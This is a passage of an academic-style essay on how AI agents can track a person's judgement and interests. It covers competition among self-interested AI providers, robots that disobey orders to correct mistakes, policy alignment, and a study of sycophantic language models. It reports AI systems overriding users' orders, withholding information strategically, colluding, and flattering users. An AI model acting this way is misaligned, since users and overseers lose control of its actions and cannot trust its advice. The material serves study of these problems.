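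The system can sometimes choose well without learning the person's standard. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that a patient will accept any treatment up to some level of risk, but the level varies unpredictably from case to case. Past data can't reveal her limit in a new case, so a system that guessed the limit and chose any treatment below its guess would often be wrong. But if the system knows that at least one available treatment is acceptable, it can succeed without tracking her limit by always choosing the least risky treatment, because it knows that she never objects to less risk.

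### Competition among misaligned advisers

So far the options have come from agents with no stake in her choice, but companies that supply AI models often have a stake. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a person can sometimes do as well with several self-interested providers as with a single perfectly aligned one.

In their setup, the person has to choose an action whose value depends on facts she doesn't know, and the providers have relevant information. Each provider releases a model, which amounts to a fixed rule for what to reply at any point in a conversation. The person knows these rules, talks to the models, draws the correct conclusions and takes the action that looks best to her. Each provider designs its rule to steer her towards the action it prefers.

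The central condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' utilities comes close to hers. If u(a, y) is the value to her of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to provider i, there must be weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to one, and a constant c, such that

| Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to every action changes no choice. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull of the providers' utilities, so this is the convex hull condition. It can hold when no single provider is anywhere near aligned, and adding providers can only make it easier to meet.

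Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.5 to her patient and drug B is worth 0.6, and each company's model adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug. A's model rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, so it ranks A first. B's model rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. Averaging the two models' ratings gives 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is 0.1 too high for both drugs and so preserves the doctor's ranking.

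The doctor never has to compute this average, but it ensures that some company gains from telling her the truth. Suppose the two models have left her believing that A is better. If either company switched to a model that told her everything relevant, she would prescribe B and gain 0.1. A's maker would lose 0.1 and B's maker would gain 0.3, so their average gain would also be 0.1. Whenever full information would help her, it would also help at least one company, which therefore has a reason to provide it. So in a Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own model, full information would not help her any further. If the average matches her utility only to within ε, each side of the comparison can be off by ε, so she may fall short of what she would get with full information by up to 2ε.

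Collina and colleagues prove versions of this result for people who use the models in different ways.

| How she uses the models | Further assumption | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to all of them and acts optimally | Her action would be the same whichever provider switched to the aligned rule | Within 2ε of what an aligned provider would give her |
| Talks to all of them, reports her beliefs honestly and favours better actions without always taking the best | Her information and the providers' are substitutes | Within 2ε of the best possible result, minus losses from estimation and imperfect choice |
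| Tests all of them and then uses only the best | None | Within 2ε of what an aligned provider would give her |

The assumption in the top row holds whenever an aligned provider could teach her which action is best, because once she knew the best action, she would take it no matter who had taught her.

In the middle row, she picks each action with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is the action's estimated value to her. A larger λ makes her more likely to take the best action. With four actions and λ = 50, she loses at most 0.028 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, by choosing this way. Two pieces of information are substitutes when having one makes the other less useful, as with two noisy readings of the same blood pressure. This version still works if she learns only roughly how good each action is, but its guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest. The proof requires about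 8 × 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation to estimate the values of four actions to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Real conversations might settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The bottom row needs no further assumption because she deals with a single provider. If the aligned rule would serve her better than anything on offer, any provider that adopted it would win her over, and she would then act the same way whichever provider it was. The model assumes that the providers she rejects still care what she does. That is plausible for drug companies, which want sales whichever company's model the doctor uses.

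### Two lawyers who ignore each other

The convex hull condition isn't enough if the providers don't respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this in an appendix, using an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. In every case the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

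Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, and each plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge who knows only that guilt is more likely than not will convict. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent, and also half the time when he is guilty. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and in this example she then acquits.

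The judge averages 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also have averaged 5/3 by convicting everybody without listening to either lawyer, so she gains nothing from their information. A prosecutor who took account of the defence would reveal the truth, because he would then secure a conviction in every guilty case instead of half of them, doubling his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. A person who consults several AI models gets this protection only if each provider responds to what its competitors' models tell her.

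### Evidence from language models

Collina and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether a mix of language models can match a person better than any single model does. In one, they had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person and score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The same model then scored them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions, which represented 100 imperfect attempts to align an AI with that person. In another, the target was each film's average human rating in the MovieLens dataset, and 100 differently prompted versions of a language model served as the AIs.

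The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 versions available, the best mix with non-negative weights had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on ETHICS and about 75% less on MovieLens. It typically used only 18 versions on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens did worse than the best single version. The results were similar when the AIs had quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

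The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains people's answers to Pew surveys and the answers of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people on each of several topic groups, the best non-negative mix of the models was consistently closer to the person's answers than the best single model.

The OpinionQA result is the most relevant because it concerns individual people. In ETHICS, the "person" was the same language model as the AIs, so a good match is less surprising. All three experiments measured average error, but the theorems require the mix to be close for every action in every situation. A mix that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong about the most important decision.

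Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to five or six providers, in which the person had no information of her own and each provider sent one message. She always did at least as well as the 2ε bound guarantees, though in some games no better. Adding a second provider usually improved her outcome substantially. The games were tables of numbers with exact solutions, so the results are a check on the mathematics and don't show whether companies would behave this way.

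The guarantee also applies only to one person, or to many people who want the same thing. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider users with different preferences. If providers can give each user a different model, and a version of the mix condition holds for each user, everyone does nearly as well as she would with an aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share. If each provider has to release one model for everybody, in some equilibria the models reveal almost nothing. A provider may withhold a fact that every user would benefit from knowing, because it would lead some of them to act in ways the provider dislikes.

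A shared model can still serve everyone under stronger assumptions, including that some providers' utilities are close to mixes of their users' utilities. When the researchers tested this on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors were about 40% larger than for the weaker condition. A new user with different preferences can also undo the guarantee for existing users of a shared model, but not for users of personalised models.

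### A single misaligned adviser

Competition matters so much because a lone adviser can often give useless advice. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI that has the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The person wants to get as many right as possible, while the AI's goal is for her to answer yes as often as possible. Like the competing providers, the AI commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and she knows the rule.

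In one example, the correct answer to a question is yes with probability 0.3. Without advice, the person answers no and is right 70% of the time. The AI's best rule for increasing yes answers is to recommend yes whenever that is correct, and also in three-sevenths of the cases where it isn't. It then recommends yes 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, which is just enough for her to follow the recommendation. It recommends no in the other 40% of cases and is always right. Overall she is still right 30% + 40% = 70% of the time, but the AI has raised the share of yes answers from 0% to 60%.

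With many questions, she still gains nothing if the answers are independent of each other. If they are related, the AI can't always change her belief about one without revealing something about another, so she may learn something useful. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI follows a rule that is best for itself, its advice removes at most half of the errors she would have made without it. Since she can get at least half the answers right unaided, her number of correct answers can rise by at most 50%. In their best example, which has six related questions, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, about 26%. The largest possible improvement is between 26% and 50%.

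This bound is for the case where the AI's goal is to get one answer chosen regardless of the truth. The investment adviser with a small bias was much more useful because he wanted nearly what his client wanted.

### The older economics of competing experts

Economists worked out much of this argument before anyone applied it to AI. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied interested parties who can withhold evidence but can't lie. They showed that even a naive decision-maker, who takes the evidence at face value, can reach the decision she would make with full information if, for every wrong decision she might make, at least one informed party would prefer the right one and can prove the facts.

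When the convex hull condition holds exactly, at least one party must prefer the right decision whenever it is better for her, because it is then also better according to the weighted mix of the parties' utilities. The two accounts differ in what makes the parties' statements credible. Milgrom and Roberts rely on evidence that she can check, while Collina and colleagues rely on her knowing each model's rule.

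Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that experts can sometimes be fully informative with neither kind of support. His experts can say anything, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but they advise on a decision with more than one dimension. Suppose a woman is deciding how much to put into stocks and how much life insurance to buy. One adviser earns commission on stocks and the other on insurance, and each knows the right answer to both questions. She can ask the stock seller about insurance and the insurance seller about stocks. Neither has any reason to lie about the question she asks him, however large his commission on the other product.

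Battaglini's result extends to more complicated cases, as long as the experts' biases point in different directions. But it shows only that an informative equilibrium exists. There is also an equilibrium in which the experts say nothing informative and she ignores them. Collina and colleagues can prove theorems about AI providers that cover every equilibrium because they assume the providers commit to fixed models. They acknowledge that this assumption may fit less well as AI agents come to remember past conversations and adapt, and that models like Crawford and Sobel's may then be more relevant.

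### When choosing fails

In all of these arrangements, the outputs track the person's judgement because she chooses among them, so much depends on how well she can judge. In the competition model, she knows how every provider's model behaves and draws the right conclusions from all of its outputs. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylized and note that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. The version in which she picks one provider requires less reasoning, but she still has to find out how well each model would serve her on average. She can do this for film recommendations by watching a few films, but a patient who follows a model's advice on cancer treatment may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

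When people can't judge quality, competition may reward whatever persuades them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) presents experimental evidence that optimising language models for market success can make them misaligned. According to the paper, the harm from deceptive product claims and disinformation usually falls on the public, while companies gain from more effective sales pitches.

If the convex hull condition holds exactly, no secret agreement can make every provider in the mix better off than full information would. Their weighted average would then rise, and the person's own result would rise with it, but she can't do better than she would with full information. A cartel therefore needs some members to compensate others. In the drug example, even a cartel with such compensation would do no harm, since the companies' combined interest ranks the drugs as the doctor does.

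But suppose A's maker adds 0.2 to its own drug and B's maker adds 0.6. The condition still holds if A's maker has a weight of three-quarters and B's maker one-quarter, since the mix adds 0.15 to both drugs. If the companies can share their profits, however, they will count each other's gains as much as their own. They would then jointly prefer the doctor to prescribe B unless A was better by more than 0.2, and B's maker could pay A's maker to keep quiet about A's advantages. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only what one provider could gain by acting alone.

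Providers can all withhold useful information without colluding if they benefit from the same mistake. Suppose going without treatment is worth 0.65 to a patient, while a drug is worth 0.8 half the time and 0.6 the other half, and she can't tell which. An honest adviser would tell her when to skip the drug, giving her an average of 0.725. If every adviser gains 0.2 whenever she takes the drug, each does best by telling her nothing. She then takes it every time, because its average value of 0.7 is still higher than that of no treatment. Adding more advisers with the same incentive wouldn't help, but one with no stake in the drug would be enough, provided she could understand its advice.

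Unintended errors can have the same effect. Collina and colleagues suggest that if developers all aim at the person's utility but make random errors, the average of many models will be close to it. With 10 actions and 10 possible states of the facts, by their formula, 415 models are enough to be 95% sure that the average is within 0.1 of her utility for every action in every state. The estimate is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but it assumes that the models' errors are independent. Many of the errors are probably shared, because developers use similar methods and train their models on much of the same text. Likewise, if the five proposals on a menu come from copies of one model and always succeed or fail together, the chance that one of them suits her is still only 30%.

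## When a person's judgement and interests come apart

A patient who picks from a list of treatments can pick one that is bad for her because she misread the list or misjudged what a treatment would be like. An agent that noticed the mistake might serve her better by giving her a different treatment. Whether it should depends on how often it would be right, and on whether being right is enough to justify overriding her choice.

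### Robots that disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and can either carry it out or do something else. The robot wants whatever is best for the person. She knows what she values, but the robot has to work it out from her orders. Her reward from action a in situation s is

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) lists features of the action, such as its price and how long it takes, and θ lists the weights she gives them. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

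The person doesn't always order the best action. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues mostly analyse, where actions don't affect later situations, she orders action a with probability proportional to e^(R(s, a)/β). When β is near zero, she almost always orders the best action, and as β grows, her orders become more random. She is more likely to make a mistake when the options are almost equally good.

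Suppose a woman tells the robot each week whether to book her a fast train or a cheap one. She always prefers the same one, but asks for the other by mistake one time in five. An obedient robot books the right train 80% of the time. A robot that starts with no idea of her preference can't do better than that on the first order. By the third order, it can book whichever train she has asked for more often and be right about 90% of the time. By the eleventh, it will be right almost 99% of the time. If she has ordered the fast train eight times out of ten and then orders the cheap one, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that she prefers the fast one.

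Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot averages all the possible weights, counting each by how probable her orders make it, and then chooses the best action for that average. On average, this robot never does worse than an obedient one, because obeying is always one of its options and it picks the option with the highest expected reward. It can do better only if it sometimes disobeys, since otherwise it does exactly what the obedient robot does.

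Full obedience is best only if the person is perfectly rational. If she always orders the best action, any weights that fit her past orders also make her latest order the best choice, so the robot has no reason to depart from it. If she makes mistakes, a robot that sees enough orders will learn her weights and start to correct her, until it obeys only when her order is the best action. In the long run, the robot can improve more on the orders of a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because each order is weaker evidence.

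This robot disobeys the woman's orders but still tracks her preferences. If she had preferred the cheap train, she would have ordered it most of the time, and the robot would have booked it. The result therefore doesn't support ignoring the person, because a robot that booked the fast train for everyone would be wrong every week for a woman who preferred the cheap one, however many orders she gave.

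The robot can correct only errors that vary from one choice to the next. If the woman ordered the fast train every week because she wrongly believed it had a quiet carriage, the robot would conclude that she liked fast trains. The model excludes this case by assuming that she knows her own weights and that her errors are random.

### What the robot's model leaves out

Suppose a different woman never gives a mistaken order. She asks for the fast train on four trips out of five. On the fifth, she travels with her mother, who uses a wheelchair, and asks for the cheap train because only that one has step-free access. Her orders have the same proportions as those of the woman who makes mistakes. If the robot's list of features includes price and speed but not step-free access, it will treat her orders for the cheap train as mistakes and book the fast one, and more orders will only increase its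 confidence in that interpretation. It will be right on 80% of trips, while an obedient robot would be right on all of them.

Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten actions and ten features. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to at first, but still did better than the always-obedient robot. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) followed the simulated robots for 100 steps. By then the irrelevant features no longer hurt performance, but the robot with missing features was still wrongly correcting the person.

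One partial safeguard uses a simpler robot, which acts on whatever weights make the orders so far most probable. This robot will follow a person's first order if any weights would make that order the best action. If it often gets orders that no weights could explain, its list of features is probably incomplete. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders while it checked how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share was too low, it went on obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the list was complete.

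The check wouldn't help the woman who travels with her mother. Someone who cared about money could have ordered the cheap train, so none of her orders would look odd on its own. A robot could soon find out by asking her "Are you sure?", but the robot in the model has no way to ask. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide when to obey, but for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

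### The same values with different beliefs

An agent could know exactly what a person values and still do things she would reject, because it has different beliefs about what will happen. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, compares two ways of helping her. An agent that has learned her utility function U, but trusts its own beliefs, takes the action a with the highest value of

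Σₛ P_agent(s | a) U(s),

where s ranges over the ways the world might turn out. An agent with what Demski calls policy alignment replaces P_agent with P_person, her own beliefs about what would follow if the agent took that action.

Suppose a patient would count a successful operation as a gain of 10 and a failed one as a loss of 20. She thinks the operation has a 50% chance of success, and the agent thinks 80%. By her beliefs it is worth −5, and by the agent's it is worth 4. An agent that trusts its own beliefs operates, and the policy-aligned agent doesn't. Demski's example is a plan that the AI expects to turn out very well and humans expect to turn out very badly, with no time to find out who is right. He thinks the policy-aligned agent is right to hold back.

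He also doubts that an agent can cleanly separate what a person values from what she believes. A person who ignores all evidence that love isn't real may be certain that it is real, or may not care what happens if it isn't. She would make the same choices in either case. An agent that inferred her values from her behaviour and then substituted its own beliefs for hers might therefore discard part of what she wants.

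A commenter objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the person would disapprove because she didn't know that it knew. Demski replied that it depends on how reliable she thinks the AI is. If she trusts it when it claims to know the numbers, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets in those cases, but otherwise she has no reason to want the ticket. For a $2 ticket with a $1 million prize, she should approve if she thinks such claims are right more than once in 500,000 times, so even a very sceptical person might want the AI to buy it.

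The commenter suggested that Demski had shown only that maximising someone's utility is hard. She would have been happy with an agent that somehow had her true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it couldn't justify them to anyone. Demski partly agreed about the difficulty, but he wouldn't call such an agent aligned in his sense unless it could explain to people why its beliefs were right. Without an explanation, they would have no reason to trust it, and might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down.

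Someone else objected that an agent limited to what she would prefer now might as well take orders, since a cleverer agent is meant to achieve things she couldn't have foreseen. Demski answered that a policy-aligned agent can still search through far more plans than she could. It can also use any source of beliefs that she trusts more than her own. The patient who wants radiotherapy because she thinks surgery means a month in hospital probably accepts that the hospital's records are more accurate than her impression, so the agent can use the records. In such cases policy alignment follows something close to her considered judgement.

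But if the agent is allowed to keep explaining its plan until she approves, it may also be able to manipulate her into approving. A third commenter preferred a compromise in which the agent acts on its own beliefs but asks her whenever they would lead it too far from what she would approve. That seems sensible when there is time to ask, but otherwise someone still has to decide whose beliefs to trust.

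### Predicting her own enjoyment

People can be wrong even about their own future feelings. Psychologists call predictions of these feelings affective forecasts. *Affective forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews evidence that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. One reason is that they focus on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover.

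*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people would do better to rely on somebody else's experience. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, based on either the man's photograph and a profile he had written or only a report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Predictions based on the other woman's report had errors about half as large. The accuracy figures cover 25 of the women, presumably because the first to meet each man had no report to read.

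A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, gave the same result. In both experiments, the participants and independent judges wrongly believed that information about the event itself would have been more helpful.

The speed-dating result has a possible flaw. After making their predictions, all the women saw whatever information they had missed, so that they went into the dates equally informed. If reading a favourable report made a woman enjoy her date more, the report would have been a better guide partly because it influenced her enjoyment.

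A stranger's experience is also a good guide only if people react similarly, a limit Gilbert accepts in *Pleasure by Proxy* (Harvard Magazine, 2010). Suppose people's enjoyment of an event varies around its average with standard deviation σ. If a woman predicts that she will feel as one random stranger did, her average squared error is 2σ², because her own reaction and the stranger's both vary. If she uses the average of n strangers' reactions instead, the error is σ²(1 + 1/n).

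| How much reactions vary (σ, on a 100-point scale) | Typical error from one stranger | Typical error from ten strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21 | 16 |
| 30 | 42 | 31 |

If her own forecasts typically miss by 25 points, she should trust even a single stranger's forecast over her own when σ is 15, but should trust her own when σ is 30. Someone with unusual reactions should be slower to trust strangers, just as someone with unusual wishes has more to lose from majority rule.

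An agent that relied on strangers' reports would not track the woman's forecast, yet it could predict her enjoyment better than she could. But enjoyment is only part of her interests. She might have good reasons to go on a date she didn't expect to enjoy.

An agent can also use what it knows to improve her judgement instead of bypassing it. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe exercises by Peter Ubel and colleagues that made people's forecasts about life with a health condition more accurate by drawing their attention to how they would adapt.

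### Two standards for patients

Surrogates who decide for incapacitated patients face the same choice between a patient's judgement and her interests. The substituted judgement standard requires them to decide as she would have, even if she would have decided badly, while the best interests standard requires them to pursue what is good for almost anyone, such as relief from pain, a longer life and the ability to enjoy it.

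The two standards conflict when an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to survive. If her husband knows that she would refuse it, the doctors should withhold it under substituted judgement. They should give it under a best interests standard that counts mainly her survival. The case for substituted judgement is that she could have refused if she were awake, and that losing consciousness shouldn't transfer her decision to people who reject her religion. She also knows more than they do about what makes her life good. A defender of autonomy would add that the decision is hers even if she is mistaken.

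Surrogates can apply the best interests standard even when a patient has left no evidence of her wishes, or never had any on the matter. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but took his disability into account, and it allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy. Most patients in his situation choose chemotherapy, but he wouldn't have understood why people were making him suffer. Critics have replied that his inability to understand is a reason based on his interests, and that he had no judgement about chemotherapy for anyone to follow.

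Substituted judgement can also go wrong when there is evidence of what the patient would choose. Surrogates mispredict patients' choices about a third of the time, and those choices may themselves rest on poor forecasts of what illness is like. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia who seems remarkably happy. He supposes that, while still competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin would honour it because it expresses her considered view of how her whole life should go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that this would let a woman who enjoys her life die for the sake of values she no longer understands. Even an agent that perfectly tracked Margo's earlier judgement would not settle this dispute.

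English law combines the two standards. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to decide in the patient's best interests, but also to consider her past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. I think this is the better approach, because a patient's judgement is evidence about her interests and also matters to her in its own right. But the Act doesn't specify how much weight her wishes should have, so two conscientious surrogates can apply it and reach opposite decisions.

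### Agents that agree too readily

An agent can fail in the opposite way, by endorsing whatever a person has done or wants to do. AI researchers call this sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models and then tested its effects on people.

To measure it, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models said the poster was not. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the newest model was GPT-5, so the figure may not hold for models in late 2026. The forum's verdict is also a rough standard, since the researchers took it from the top comment.

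They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI's reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards the participants rated themselves and the AI, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

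| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

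People who had used the sycophantic AI also trusted it more. Some described it as objective and fair, about as often as people who had used the critical one did. One possible explanation for the drop in willingness to apologise is that the sycophantic AI less often mentioned the other person or how that person might see things.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

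These differences don't show how much harm the sycophantic AI did, because the other AI in the live comparison was deliberately critical rather than neutral. Some of the gap could have come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologised. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of them may have been right not to apologise. The experiment with imagined disputes is better evidence of harm, since other people had already judged the actions in those disputes to be wrong, but its participants had nothing at stake.

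A sycophantic agent can approve of a person's actions whatever she thinks of them. It then isn't tracking her judgement at all, though it may seem to be tracking it too closely. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong", the agent may tell her that she didn't, contradicting her judgement in order to please her. She may well agree with the agent afterwards, but only because it has changed her mind.

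This also creates a problem for agents that infer what a person wants from her reactions. Milli and colleagues assume that her preferences stay fixed while the robot learns about them, and that her mistakes are random. If she consistently rates flattering replies higher, an agent that learns from her ratings will infer that she values flattery. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers who train models on users' immediate satisfaction may strengthen sycophancy in this way, and that they have little commercial reason to stop.

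### The benevolent master

Pettit would object to an agent that a person had no power to stop, even if it never flattered her and overrode her only when that was better for her. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discusses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald is devoted to Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and customs of the time would let him stop her if he changed his mind. Pettit argues that Nora isn't free, because she can do as she likes only as long as her husband allows it.

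Pettit supports this with an argument about flattery. Suppose Nora were free whenever Torvald didn't interfere. Then if he became stricter, she could make herself free again by charming him into relenting. Pettit finds this absurd, because having to charm someone for permission is a sign of being in that person's power.

Pettit objects to a master because the person subject to him doesn't control his power to interfere, whether or not he tracks what she wants. Torvald might know Nora's wishes perfectly, grant every one of them, and still be her master. An adviser who never asks a client what she thinks has no such power over her if she can ignore his advice. Choosing an agent who resembles her gives a person some control, but it won't last if she can't dismiss the agent later. A robot that books the fast train when its user orders the cheap one could correct her mistakes without becoming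 her master, provided it booked the cheap one as soon as she repeated the order.

Someone who believes that only welfare matters can accept most of what Pettit says about real masters. A woman who depends on a man's goodwill may worry about losing it, hide her opinions and get little practice at making decisions. He may also turn cruel. These are all losses of welfare or risks of such losses, and on this view there is nothing else to object to.

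The utilitarian R. M. Hare defended this position in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). He imagined an island where slaves lived under humane laws and were much better off than the free inhabitants of a neighbouring island. Hare accepted that if the facts were like that, abolishing slavery there might be wrong. He thought we find this shocking because our moral intuitions fit the world we live in, where people with such power over others nearly always abuse it. Those intuitions are worth keeping, but they are not a reliable guide to an imaginary case without the usual dangers.

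I find this the strongest reply to Pettit because it explains the intuition he relies on without dismissing it, and it makes the disagreement precise. Suppose a woman's welfare would be 10 under a kind master, 8 if she made her own decisions, and 0 if the master turned cruel. Someone who counts only welfare would prefer the master if the chance of his turning cruel was below 20%. Pettit would say that she was unfree under the master even if that chance was zero, and that her freedom is worth some loss of welfare.

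Pettit and someone who counts only welfare could still agree on keeping the power to dismiss most actual agents, since it is hard to be confident that an agent will stay kind once nobody can remove it. They would disagree about an agent whose kindness was almost certain. The person who counts only welfare would give up the power to dismiss it if keeping that power made her life even slightly worse, whereas Pettit would want her to keep it.

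## What more information changes

Some agents serve a person badly because they want something different from what she wants, and others because they don't know enough. More information can fix the second problem, but how much it helps depends on what it is about. The size of a patient's tumour and the length of each treatment are information about the case. The share of patients in her situation who choose surgery is information about people in general. What she told the nurse, or wrote to her sister last year, is information about her.

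### Bias and ignorance

The investment adviser with a bias of 0.2 knew exactly what fraction of her savings his client should put into stocks, and he still chose 0.2 too much. Suppose he knows less than that. If his information is I, his best estimate of the right fraction t is E[t | I], and he chooses that estimate plus his bias b. Her expected loss is

E[(E[t | I] + b − t)²] = b² + E[Var(t | I)].

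The first term is his bias squared. The second is the uncertainty about t that his information leaves, on average.

If an adviser knows no more than his client, his uncertainty is 1/12, or 0.083, and she loses 0.123 by letting him decide. She would lose only 0.083 by deciding alone, because she would be equally uncertain but without his bias. If he is fully informed, she loses 0.040 by delegating. Delegating is better once his information removes more than 0.040 of the 0.083, or about 48% of the uncertainty. Knowing only whether the right fraction is above or below a half is enough, because it removes 75% of the uncertainty and reduces her loss to 0.061.

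The adviser would have to remove only 12% of the uncertainty if his bias were 0.1, but 94% if it were 0.28. Information about the case never reduces the loss from bias, so bias accounts for about a third of the client's loss when the adviser knows nothing about the case and all of it when he is fully informed.

An adviser who only wants to serve his client can also be wrong about what she wants. Suppose the best fraction to hold in stocks for each client is t plus an adjustment for her taste for risk, and this adjustment varies between clients with a standard deviation of 0.15. The adviser starts with no knowledge of t, and he thinks clients on average want 0.1 more in stocks than they do.

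| What the adviser has learned | Loss from ignorance of the case | Loss from misjudging clients in general | Loss from not knowing this client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.116 |
| The case | 0 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| The case and the average taste | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| The case and her own taste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He can reach the third row without tracking anybody, but to reach the last row he has to respond to her own taste.

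### When case facts help

If we count agreements instead of squared errors, a new fact about the case may help a great deal or not at all. Suppose half the patients with a certain tumour want surgery and half want six weeks of radiotherapy. An agent that doesn't track their judgement can agree with only 50% of them. It then learns which patients live near the hospital. If 80% of those patients want radiotherapy and only 20% of the others do, the agent can book radiotherapy for those who live nearby and surgery for the rest, and agree with 80% of all patients. Learning whether the tumour is on the left or the right wouldn't help if the patients in each group were still evenly divided.

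An agent that keeps collecting facts about patients divides them into smaller and smaller groups. It will approach full agreement with their judgements only if those facts determine what patients want. If two women with the same scan, job and journey to the hospital still want different things, searching their medical records further won't help the agent predict which woman wants what, unless the records contain traces of what each woman thinks.

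The agent also has to know which treatment most patients in each group prefer. If it believed that patients who lived far away preferred radiotherapy and those nearby preferred surgery, it would agree with only 20% of them. This mistake is easy to correct, because if 80% of a group prefers one treatment, asking 15 of its members will identify the majority preference more than 99% of the time.

### Mistakes about people in general

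Doctors usually know more about the case than the patient does, but they can be badly wrong about what patients want. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argue that choosing a treatment requires accurately diagnosing the patient's preferences as well as her disease. In an example from the article, reported by Dartmouth (2012), doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% of patients said they did.

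Those doctors could have read every scan perfectly and still recommended the wrong operation. A survey of former patients would have corrected most of the error without the doctors having to ask the woman in front of them anything, but it would not have helped them identify the 7%.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct such beliefs. In *Patients' preferences matter*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn call the misdiagnosis silent because doctors rarely find out they have made it. A patient who gets the wrong operation may assume it was the only sensible one.

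Other people also have trouble judging the public's taste. In *Do we know others' visual liking?*, participants guessed how much the public would like what they saw. Their guesses were less accurate than they would have been if participants had just reported how much they liked it themselves.

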